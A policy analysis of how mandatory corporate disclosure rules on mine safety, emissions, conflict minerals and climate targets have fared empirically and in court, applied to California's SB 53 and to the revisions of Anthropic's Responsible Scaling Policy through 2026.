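Since 2013, listed companies incorporated in the United Kingdom have had to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar et al., 2021) estimates that these companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to a control group of European companies.

In a 2020 draft, Downar and colleagues had estimated that emissions fell by 14% to 18% and that production costs rose by 9%, though the companies largely offset the increase through higher sales. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated a reduction of about 16% under the same law. The direction of the effect therefore seems more reliable than its size.

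The American program applies to individual industrial facilities, whether or not a listed company owns them. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) finds that facilities reduced their emissions by 7.9% after the government disclosed their data. Measuring emissions without publishing them seems to have had no effect. *Full Disclosure*, by contrast, describes factories that learned from having to add up their toxic releases.

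According to SMU Cox, Tomar's business school, he found that facilities were using the data to compare themselves with their peers, although he had expected to find pressure from investors, environmental groups and regulators. Concern about future legislation seems to have motivated the facilities, since a plant that emits more than similar plants has more to lose from a limit or a tax. Tomar noted in a 2023 post that an SEC disclosure rule could work through different mechanisms from the one he found.

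A company can also reduce its reported emissions by moving them elsewhere. Suppose a manufacturer emits 100 tonnes a year, 8 of them from one process. If it shuts down that process and buys the parts from a foreign supplier that emits 10 tonnes making them, its own emissions fall by 8 tonnes but global emissions rise by 2.

The British studies cover only companies' direct emissions and those from the energy they buy. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites an estimate that emissions elsewhere in the value chain are on average 11.4 times as large as the two combined. A small shift of emissions to suppliers could therefore cancel the measured reduction without showing up in the data. Jouvenot and Krueger report that companies made costly changes to their operations, which suggests that at least some of the cuts were real. *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions*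 (Mahieux, Sapra and Zhang, 2025) treats outsourcing and differences between jurisdictions' disclosure rules as central to the costs and benefits of measuring emissions, but its model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how much of their emissions companies have shifted.

The oil, gas and mining industries offer clearer evidence that disclosure rules shift investment to companies they don't cover. The EU and Canada made companies disclose what they pay foreign governments for extraction rights. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2019), in *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting*, a review of research on such mandates, describe a study by Rauter that found disclosing companies paid more for these rights but invested less, and that some of the investment went instead to companies in places without the rule.

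### Reports on conflict minerals

Another section of the Dodd-Frank Act concerns minerals whose sale could finance armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo and its neighbors. Companies that use these minerals must try to find out where they came from and report the result to the SEC, but the law doesn't restrict whom they buy from.

Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, examined what distinguishes companies that can vouch for their supply chains from those that cannot. They used all the reports from 2014 and 2015, about 1,300 a year according to Journalist's Resource's *Conflict Minerals* (2016). Their later Harvard Business Review article gives the result in its title, *80% Of Companies Don't Know If Their Products Contain Conflict Minerals*. In July 2016, Chasan reported for Bloomberg that more than 70% of companies still could not make a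 determination.

According to the law firm Davis Polk, 80% of companies said they had exercised due diligence, and the vast majority of those had used an OECD framework. But the smelters and refiners relied on paper documents that were easy to forge, and investigators had found a black market in the tags meant to certify tin. Only six companies filed an independent audit in the second year. *Shining Light on Global Supply Chains* (Sarfaty, 2015) found, based on the quality of the reported measures, that only about 7% of companies had strong due diligence in 2014.

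These figures measure what companies knew, so they can't establish whether the law changed where companies bought minerals or how much money reached armed groups. They do show that when companies are required to investigate, many can follow similar procedures and very few find answers. An AI developer could likewise run every evaluation in its framework, honestly report that it could not determine whether its model had crossed a danger threshold, and still comply with the framework.

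### What the successful rules had in common

The mine and emissions rules required companies to report things that could be counted. They covered many similar operations, and outsiders could get data on conduct without relying on companies' written descriptions. Someone could also respond to the disclosures, even if only a competitor or a worried executive.

| | Mine safety | Greenhouse gases | Conflict minerals |
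|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Citations, danger orders and deaths | Tonnes emitted | Attempts to trace minerals |
| Basis for comparison | Thousands of mines, including many outside the rule | Similar facilities, or companies in other countries | Many companies, but with very different supply chains |
| Check on the report | Federal inspection records | Standard measurements, some held by regulators | Mostly suppliers' documents |
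| Who may have responded | Investors and executives | Peers, investors and companies expecting tougher laws | Activists and customers, who often got no clear answer |

Safety frameworks compare poorly on most of these points. They mainly describe procedures, and each developer chooses its own thresholds. A regulator could ask for countable facts, such as how many models a company used internally before finishing its required tests, or how many days it took to fix a serious security flaw. But the outcome that matters most, a catastrophe that kills more than 50 people, may never provide useful statistics. The median mine in the safety study had no serious injuries in a given year, but such injuries are common enough to measure across thousands of mines. Catastrophes should be so rare that several years without one would provide almost no evidence about whether a framework had reduced the risk.

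The small number of developers makes even common events hard to interpret. Suppose five developers each have ten security incidents a year. If one halves its count after hiring a better security chief, the total falls by 10%, about as much as citations fell in the mine study. There is also no good comparison group, because developers too small for SB 53's framework duty differ from the large ones in money, staff and the capabilities of their models.

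The small number of AI developers mainly makes the effect of disclosure harder to measure, and the developers might still influence one another. The facilities in Tomar's study needed to know how they compared with their peers, and that comparison would be easier among five competitors than among thousands, provided they published comparable figures. Researchers can most easily find effects where outcomes are countable and companies are numerous, so the published successes may exaggerate how much those two conditions matter to whether disclosure changes companies' conduct.

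The effect of disclosure on conduct is harder to measure without an independent record of that conduct. Federal inspectors provide one for mines, since they must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. SB 53 does not provide for equivalent inspections of AI developers, and the developers themselves write the confidential reports that California receives.

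Even when disclosure is mandatory, a separate record can be needed to check whether companies comply. Christensen, Hail and Leuz cite a study by Peters and Romi that checked whether companies had disclosed certain federal environmental penalties in their SEC filings, as the rules required. The non-compliance rate was 72%. The researchers could discover this only because the environmental regulator had its own list of penalties.

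Among the readers who can act on a disclosure, AI developers probably have the most reason to fear legislators. A company that looks careless beside its competitors may prompt legislators to set minimum safety standards, much as a plant with high emissions may prompt a carbon tax. This incentive to be careful would weaken if Congress barred the states from adding new duties and added none of its own. Listed developers also have to consider investors, but investors may welcome the removal of a costly safeguard. Mining shareholders, by contrast, had financial as well as moral reasons to dislike the violations in the disclosed records, because those violations could lead to fines or shut part of a mine.

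### How far the results generalize

Most of the studies that Christensen, Hail and Leuz review found that companies improved the conduct they had to disclose, often with some loss of productivity or profit. But the rules usually covered a narrow set of facts, and legislators often adopted them specifically to change behavior, so the reviewers doubt that the results extend to a broad reporting mandate.

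A Chinese rule provides some evidence that broader reports can also work. In 2008 two stock exchanges made some of their listed companies publish social responsibility reports covering subjects from consumer protection to the environment. Chen and colleagues, whose study the review describes, found that industrial wastewater and sulfur dioxide emissions fell in cities with more of these companies, and that the companies' profits declined. Researchers can therefore detect a change in conduct alongside broad reporting if they can measure that conduct separately. It is harder to tell whether the reports caused the change, because Chinese companies also have strong reasons to please local officials.

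None of these studies tests the effect of requiring companies to publish and justify changes to their promises. The mine rule comes closest because it uses Form 8-K, but it requires a company to report an inspector's finding of present danger, not its own decision to abandon a safeguard. A comparable AI rule would require a public filing whenever an outside evaluator found that a developer had trained or used a model without a specified safeguard.

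Christensen, Hail and Leuz say three conditions must hold for disclosure to make companies reduce the harm they do to others. The standards must be specific and well enforced, poor performers must not already be disclosing their failings voluntarily, and the people who want to exert pressure must be able to understand the information. The three authors illustrate the last condition with air travel, where the Federal Aviation Administration has wide powers to regulate safety directly. They think publishing safety data on each airline and letting passengers decide which to trust is unlikely to be an effective substitute, because the field is so complex. Unlike passengers, who can refuse to board a plane, the victims of an AI catastrophe might never have used the model that caused it.

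## Climate disclosure rules and the fate of companies' targets

Emissions reports describe the past, but many companies have also promised to cut their emissions by a stated amount before a stated year. These targets resemble safety promises more closely than the reports do, because they are public, they concern the company's own conduct, and in most places the company can revise or delete them at will. Targets also have end dates, so researchers can check what became of them.

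### How the targets for 2020 ended

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced 1,041 companies that had set themselves emissions targets for 2020, using yearly surveys by CDP, an organization that collects climate data from companies. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

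A target counted as achieved if the company told CDP that it had met it. It counted as failed if the company was still reporting on it in the 2021 survey and had not met it. It counted as disappeared if the company kept answering the survey but stopped reporting on the target before 2021 without having met it. For example, a company might announce a target in 2016, report progress in 2017 and 2018, and never mention it again.

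| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies that issued a press release on the outcome | Companies whose outcome the media covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

A target's disappearance does not always mean the company failed. Some companies replaced the old target with a more ambitious one, and as a group the companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions about as much as those that met theirs. But they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years, and 63% of those with targets for an absolute amount of emissions would have missed them, judging by their own figures. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

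Finnair shows how hard the two kinds are to tell apart. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's 2020 target was missing from its financial statements when 2020 arrived. New goals to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045 had replaced it. Someone who read only the new goals would have thought the airline was becoming more ambitious.

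Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Of those 78 companies, 26 admitted the failure, 16 of them in plain words such as "missed". The media covered three failures, about one in nine of those that companies had admitted and none of the others. In the earlier illustration of specific and vague promises, a company broke its promise quietly whenever the chance of detection was below 0.1. Here the rate of media coverage was about 0.03 across all 88 failures, and the media seem to have discovered none of them independently.

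In the study, companies that missed their targets also saw no significant change in share price, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals compared with companies that met them. One rating agency did mark down companies that had missed unambitious targets. Yet media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when companies first announced the targets. The NewClimate Institute, which assesses corporate climate plans, cites the study as evidence that the current system rewards ambition over action.

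There are hints that publicity would have made a difference. Two of the failures, at FedEx and Kraft Heinz, made headlines, and over about the next two weeks the companies' shares fell by 4.2% and 5.8% respectively, relative to what the market would predict. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases prove little, but if the effect is real, it penalizes the companies that were honest.

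Jiang and colleagues also compared countries with and without mandatory environmental disclosure. Where disclosure was mandatory, the targets of 34% of companies disappeared (256 of 750), against 22% elsewhere (64 of 291). Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer to let a target disappear rather than miss it publicly. They also acknowledge that companies without a mandate may report achievements of lower quality. The countries differ in many other ways, and a duty to publish environmental data need not include a duty to account for an old target. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that a general disclosure law stops companies from dropping specific targets.

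### Why companies withdraw targets

Several large companies have since publicly retreated from their climate targets. In February 2025 the American bank Wells Fargo dropped its goal of reaching net-zero emissions from the activities it finances by 2050, saying that the policies and technologies the goal depended on had not arrived. The same month, the oil company BP raised its planned annual spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion and cut its planned annual spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion. It had previously planned to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030.

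Cost seems to explain BP's decision fairly well, since investors had been complaining about its returns. Political pressure is easier to see among banks, where it took the form of a legal threat. The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in the weeks around the start of President Trump's second term, while Republican officials were accusing climate alliances of breaking antitrust law. The alliance closed in October 2025. Leaving an alliance is a smaller step than dropping a target, however, and some of the banks said they would keep their own targets.

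Canada is a better example of the effect of disclosure liability on its own. In June 2024 it passed a law requiring companies to be able to back up environmental claims about their business with an internationally recognized method. As the law passed, the Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers, removed nearly everything from its website. In April 2025 the Royal Bank of Canada retired a C$500 billion sustainable finance commitment and cited the law. In its November 2025 budget, the government proposed removing parts of the law on the grounds that some companies were slowing or reversing their environmental efforts.

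The companies' explanations are weak evidence, because a company that drops a promise would rather blame a statute or a supplier than its profit margin. The timing in the Pathways case is more persuasive, since the group removed its claims as the liability arrived. The cause matters to anyone designing a disclosure law. If companies abandon promises because keeping them is expensive, a law can at least make them admit it. If they abandon promises because the law penalizes mistaken statements, a stricter law will produce fewer promises. (Prominent retreats are also a poor guide to how common withdrawal is, and a company that keeps its target but stops talking about it leaves little for anyone to count.)

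### What the SEC would have required for targets

The SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024 that dealt with both problems, at least on paper. The rule would have required a registrant to disclose any climate target that had materially affected its business or finances, or was reasonably likely to do so. The registrant would also have had to disclose the target's time horizon, unit of measurement, any baseline, and how it planned to meet the target.

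Every year after that, the company would have had to report its progress, how it made that progress, and what it did during the year. It would also have had to disclose material spending that resulted from the target. A company that used a transition plan (a plan for adapting its business to a low-carbon economy) to manage a material risk would have had to provide a similar yearly update.

Suppose an airline promises in 2026 to cut its emissions by 40% by 2036 and orders $2 billion of new aircraft to do it. By its 2031 report, halfway through, it has cut them by 9%. Readers can see that it is far behind and has five years left to catch up. Without the yearly duty, the airline could simply have stopped mentioning the target in 2029. (The rule had no Form 8-K item for withdrawing a target, so news of a withdrawal could have waited until the next annual report.)

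The rule also had a safe harbor that would have treated disclosures about targets, transition plans, internal carbon prices and scenario analysis as forward-looking statements under the 1995 act, except for any historical facts in them. The airline would have been protected from investor suits if it sincerely aimed for 40% and fell short, but not if it had cut 9% and reported 20%. This division is sensible because liability deters honest companies more from making promises than from reporting facts.

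Jiang and colleagues cite the SEC's 2022 proposal as a remedy for disappearing targets. That proposal covered any climate target a company had set, but the SEC weakened the rule by adding a materiality condition in the final version. A target on which a company spends nothing has probably not affected its business materially, so the final rule would have covered the airline's expensive promise but might have missed a promise that another company never meant to keep.

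### From adoption to proposed repeal

The SEC's climate disclosure rule never took effect. According to the Associated Press's *SEC moves to repeal rule that requires companies to report greenhouse gas* (2026), the rule drew more than 24,000 comments over two years, and the commission's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans to adopt it. States and business groups sued at once. The cases went to the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and on 4 April 2024 the SEC suspended the rule until the court decided.

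On 27 March 2025, under Republican leadership, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule but did not repeal it. That July, it filed a status report asking the Eighth Circuit to decide the case anyway (Huber and Pierce, 2025, *SEC Responds to Eighth Circuit, Asking Eighth Circuit to Rule*). The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program called the request unusual. It had an obvious attraction, though, since a judgment that the SEC lacked authority would also have restrained later commissions, which could undo a repeal.

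The court refused and, on 12 September 2025, paused the case until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or defended it. The order left the agency to determine whether the rule would be "rescinded, repealed, modified, or defended in litigation" (quoted in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Regulatory Climate Shift*, 2025). In May 2026, after the SEC announced that it would begin the repeal process, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, one of the groups that had sued, asked the court to strike down the rule.

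On 29 May the SEC proposed to rescind the whole rule. It said in the announcement (Newsfile, 2026) that the rule exceeded the agency's legal authority and that the costs to companies outweighed the benefits to some investors. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, added that disclosure duties should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". But changing behavior is the purpose of the mine safety rule and a main purpose of the AI laws.

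The comment period closed on 3 August with more than 19,000 comments, most of them form letters. Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026) reports that the SEC told the court on 31 August that it was still reviewing them. Until the agency adopts a final repeal, the rule remains suspended and guidance from 2010 applies. Repeal would leave the general duties of securities law in place, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, so a company would still have to disclose a climate matter where those duties require it.

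### California and the European Union

California enacted two climate disclosure laws in October 2023. One of them, SB 253, requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions each year in three categories. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines the first, Scope 1, as emissions from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 as emissions from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 as emissions elsewhere in its value chain, such as those of suppliers and customers.

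SB 261 covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the same figure as in SB 53. They would have to publish a report on their websites every two years about the financial risks climate change poses to them and the measures they have taken in response. The report would follow an international framework that also covers a company's targets.

Business groups challenged both California laws, SB 253 and SB 261. On 9 November 2026, the day before the first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due, the Ninth Circuit allowed that reporting to go ahead but found that Scope 3 reporting and all of SB 261 were probably unconstitutional. Companies in California must therefore report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions but, for now, not their climate plans or promises. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the opinion's estimates of how many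 companies the laws cover, about 1,971 for SB 253 and 2,675 for SB 261.

The European Union went further than the SEC but has since pulled back. Under its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, companies follow standards that the European Commission adopted in 2023. Where the subject is material, a company with a target must report its performance against it and explain why if it changes the target before its end date. The duty to explain changes is the closest of all the climate rules to SB 53's duty to justify a material modification. The directive originally reached about 50,000 companies. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to limit it to those with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The Commission had estimated that its own proposal, a slightly smaller cut, would exempt about 80% of the companies. Lawmakers also dropped a companion supply-chain law's requirement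 that companies adopt climate transition plans.

### When a state may compel a company to describe its policies

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from compelled speech as well as censorship. How much protection a company gets depends on what the state wants it to say. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's newspaper advertisements, the Supreme Court let states require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Other rules on commercial speech face intermediate scrutiny, under which the state must show that the rule directly serves a substantial interest and isn't broader than necessary. Rules on non-commercial speech usually face strict scrutiny, under which the state must have a compelling interest and use the narrowest means available, and it normally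 loses.

Courts have mostly not applied this First Amendment analysis to securities filings, because they treat the filings as part of a wider system for regulating the sale of securities. The exception is *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, on the conflict minerals rule. Under that rule, a company that could not rule out that its products contained minerals that financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo had to state that the products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". The D.C. Circuit struck down this requirement in 2014, reasoning that it made a company tell consumers that its products were "ethically tainted", and reaffirmed the decision in 2015 over a dissent. Companies still had to investigate and file a report describing what they had done, but they did not have to use the government's label.

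*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a closer precedent for AI frameworks because it concerned a company's own policies. A California law required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on whether their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, what the definitions were, and how they enforced those terms. The state would then publish the reports. California defended the requirement as transparency about products, but the Ninth Circuit held that these provisions probably failed strict scrutiny. In the court's view, a company forced to explain its policy on extremism in the state's categories was taking a position on a contested political question. In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce the provisions. The ruling left in place a separate duty to post the terms of service.

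The climate case depended on the same distinction. In August 2025, the trial judge refused to block either law. According to Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements*, he ruled that the laws did not qualify for the special treatment given to securities filings, because they also covered private companies, but that they compelled commercial speech and would probably survive the challenge. The Ninth Circuit agreed with him only about the disclosure of Scope 1 and 2 emissions.

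WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, in which Judge Jacqueline Nguyen reasoned that Scope 1 and 2 emissions figures are facts about a company's own operations and "function like product warnings in capital markets". A company that reports them does not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. She applied intermediate scrutiny, and the law survived partly because she credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%, close to the estimates for British companies and American facilities.

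The Scope 3 requirement failed because it concerns the "diffuse third-party conduct" of suppliers and customers. SB 261 failed because it would require a company to predict how climate change will affect it and judge how to respond, which the majority considered "a speculative and contested policy question".

| Compelled statement | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Products not found to be "DRC conflict free" | D.C. Circuit, 2014 and 2015 | Unconstitutional |
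| Definitions and enforcement of policies on extremism, disinformation and similar content | Ninth Circuit, 2024 | Probably unconstitutional |
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Probably constitutional |
| Scope 3 emissions | Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Probably unconstitutional |
| Climate-related financial risks and responses | Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Probably unconstitutional |

The two Ninth Circuit rulings concern preliminary injunctions, so they are predictions about who will win. The climate ruling could also change in either direction. Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked all of SB 253. He did not think emissions data become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* expects the disagreement to lead to further review. Meanwhile, the trial court must decide whether the rest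 of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3, though the law itself provides for that.

The doctrine has also been used against disclosure laws that favor company management. Several Republican-led states passed laws requiring proxy advisers, firms that recommend how shareholders should vote, to disclose more when they oppose a company's management. Simpson Thacher (2026) reports that a federal judge blocked Oklahoma's version on 31 October, after similar orders in Kansas, Indiana and Texas.

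### Does SB 53 compel facts or opinions?

A challenger would start with the resemblance to SB 261. Both laws require a large company to publish on its own website how it assesses and responds to an uncertain future danger. Experts disagree about catastrophic risk from AI at least as much as about the financial effects of climate change. A developer that considers the idea speculative must still describe its "approach" to a category of harm that the Legislature defined, much as X had to write about extremism in California's terms. Some of that harm would come from outsiders who misuse a model, and the court thought Scope 3 emissions were too far removed from the reporting company for a similar reason. Finally, a developer that weakens its framework must explain why.

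The state's best reply is that a framework describes the developer's own operations. Whether a company tests if its models could help someone make biological weapons, and who decides how to act on the results, are facts about the company, as its emissions are. The developer chooses its own thresholds and need not declare its model dangerous, so SB 53 requires nothing like the conflict minerals label. A transparency report accompanies a product's release, so it is more readily compared to a product warning than emissions disclosures were. The developer must also comply with its framework, which makes the framework a standard for its conduct.

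The state seems to have the stronger case on descriptions of procedure and on the choice and use of outside assessors. Its case is weaker on summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, which contain predictions, and perhaps on justifications. A justification reports why the company acted, which is a fact, but giving one may require the company to discuss how dangerous AI is. A court could block the requirements for summaries and justifications and leave the rest, as the Ninth Circuit did with SB 253.

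Under strict scrutiny, few judges would deny that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over whether the law is narrowly tailored to it. A challenger could point out that SB 53 already lets developers send their internal risk assessments to a state office in confidence, and ask why the public needs to see the rest. If that argument succeeded, California might have a system like the EU's, in which the regulator sees the full document but the public might not.

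A related AI case is already before the Ninth Circuit. A trial judge denied xAI an injunction against a different California law, which requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes the state's defense of that decision on appeal. A victory for California would give SB 53 only limited help, because the contents of a dataset are past facts, not predictions. The federal government may also bring a challenge. The December 2025 executive order on state AI laws told officials to identify any that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. New York's courts are not bound by the Ninth Circuit, so the RAISE Act could fare differently.

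In these cases, judges are most willing to uphold duties to report countable facts, which are also the duties that have most clearly changed companies' conduct. They are most suspicious of duties to discuss risks and plans, which make up most of a frontier AI framework. If a legislature responded to boilerplate by requiring companies to explain their reasoning more fully, it could make its law easier to challenge in court, whereas a requirement to report numbers would be easier to defend.

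### What a duty to report progress adds

SB 53 requires a developer to publish its promises and announce material changes to them, but not to report its progress each year. In the earlier example, a company's goal is to ensure by 31 December 2027 that no single employee can copy the model weights. If the company has converted only one of its five data centers to the new controls by the spring of 2027, SB 53 does not require it to disclose the delay. Nor does it have to announce that it has missed the deadline, and the text on its website will still look as if it met the goal.

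A duty to report progress would require the company to add "one of five data centers converted" that spring. Because that statement is factual, requiring it carries less constitutional risk, and readers would learn of the trouble nine months before the deadline. In the CDP data, readers could not easily tell targets that companies had quietly abandoned from those they had replaced or met. If companies had to report on each target every year, a missing entry would be a violation, and anyone with a list of a company's promises could spot it.

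Jiang and colleagues propose that companies announce their emissions results on set dates, as they do their earnings, so that the press and other readers pay attention at the same time. This practice would be easy to apply to a handful of AI developers. It would help most with dated goals and less with a conditional promise such as a pause, for which it would be more useful for the company to report each year whether it ran the test that could trigger the pause.

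The drawback, as the theory of vague promises predicts, is that a developer that must report every year on each dated goal has a reason to set fewer of them. To address this, the SEC's climate rule paired the yearly report with a safe harbor for the goal itself. The rule never took effect, so nobody knows whether companies would have kept setting targets under it.

### How long such mandates last

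By December 2026 the SEC's climate rule had existed for 33 months without applying to anyone. Congress, by contrast, created the duties to report on mine safety and conflict minerals, and the SEC cannot repeal a statute. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are also statutes, so a new governor or attorney general could decline to enforce them but could not repeal them. Federal preemption and the First Amendment threaten them more than a change of officials does.

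Deregulation may not last either. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), A&O Shearman expects final versions of several of Atkins's reforms in early 2027 and doubts that all of them will outlast the current administration, so a company planning for 2035 can expect the rules to change more than once before then. This weakens any mandate, because companies have little reason to build a costly reporting system for a duty they expect to disappear. In California, some companies had evidently not started building one. The state's air regulator let companies that had no plans to collect emissions data as of December 2024 file a letter of explanation for the first year.

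However, a disclosure duty only has to outlast the promises it monitors. A climate target may run for ten or thirty years, so it needs a rule that survives several elections. Frontier AI developers release new models every few months, and a promise about what happens at a given capability level may come due within a year or two. Even a short-lived law could therefore still be in force when developers have to keep many of their safety promises or explain why they did not.

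## Frontier AI developers under both kinds of law

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which describes how it manages catastrophic risk from its models, in September 2023. By July 2026 it had revised the policy eight times, five of them after SB 53 took effect. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft prospectus for a public share offering. It filed a public version on 26 October and listed on 19 November. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February, listed in June.

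Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta have been registrants for many years. But advertising brings in most of their revenue, so a weaker safety framework is less likely to be material to their investors. Anthropic, by contrast, earns "substantially all" of its revenue from AI tools, according to its prospectus, which is quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

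### The end of the pause commitment

Until 2026 the RSP contained a promise close to the one the imaginary developer deletes on 1 March 2027. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

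Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry and then describes two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out the company's own safety goals, and Risk Reports estimate the risk from its deployed models. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. According to the critical post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company argued that blindly following the old principle would not make the world safer while rivals pressed ahead. Readers can examine and dispute this explanation, unlike "our evolving understanding of risk".

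Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for this impression. If investors sued a listed company over such a policy, a concession like this would help them argue that they had reasonably relied on the policy.

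On 2 April, Anthropic published version 3.1 of the policy. According to Anthropic's version log (2026), the new text clarifies that the company remains "free to take measures such as pausing" whenever it thinks fit. In less than a year, the policy had changed from a commitment not to proceed to a statement that the company may stop. Any company may stop developing a product, so the new sentence doesn't bind Anthropic to anything. Anthropic said the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance. That seems right relative to version 3.0, which had already removed the commitment.

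The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic had "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He objected that the company promises to make a good argument for releasing a model and then judges the argument itself. Version 3.2, which followed on 29 April, partly addresses this. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. But as Anthropic describes it, the change does not give the trustees a say over releases.

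Competition looks like a better explanation for the removal than SB 53. The removal came less than two months after the law took effect, and under the theory of vague promises, companies will weaken their commitments once a state can enforce them. But Karnofsky wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he started months before the governor signed the law.

There are other possible causes. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, which would have triggered a further safety requirement. The company was also about three months away from submitting its draft prospectus. With a single company and several causes acting at once, nobody can isolate the law's effect the way researchers could with thousands of mines.

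### Eight revisions and their explanations

Anthropic's log includes a reason for most changes, which is more than Item 5.05 of Form 8-K requires when a company changes its code of ethics. The table summarizes the changes up to May 2026. The last column is a judgment based on the company's own descriptions.

| Version | Change that Anthropic reported | Effect on its commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six | Looser on timing |
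| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programs and split the one for AI research in two | More detailed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from a security standard | Narrower |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Rewrote the policy around roadmaps and Risk Reports | Pause commitment removed, reporting added |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and the freedom to pause | Little change from 3.0 |
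| 3.2, April 2026 | Gave the trust powers over external review | Stronger oversight |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear from the description |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and carries a changelog that goes back to 2023.

Some of the entries show how hard it would be to apply SB 53's term "material modification". Anthropic called version 2.2 a minor revision because it only amended a footnote. The earlier footnote said the security standard was not meant to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. The new one extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The change took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Text comparison software would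 rate the two versions as almost identical, but someone worried about theft by employees would probably consider the change important.

The clarification of the AI research threshold in version 3.1 is another hard case. Version 3.0 described AI that could compress two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic specified the second meaning. Progress also depends on computing power, so researchers' productivity could double well before overall progress does, and the threshold could therefore be reached later under the meaning Anthropic chose. Anthropic may have intended that meaning all along, as it said, but the choice still affects when the company's duties begin.

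The log also has gaps. In May 2026 it offered a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0. Readers could therefore see every small edit marked, but had no such copy for the rewrite that removed the pause commitment. (A redline of a complete rewrite marks nearly everything, so a list showing what became of each old commitment would have been more useful.)

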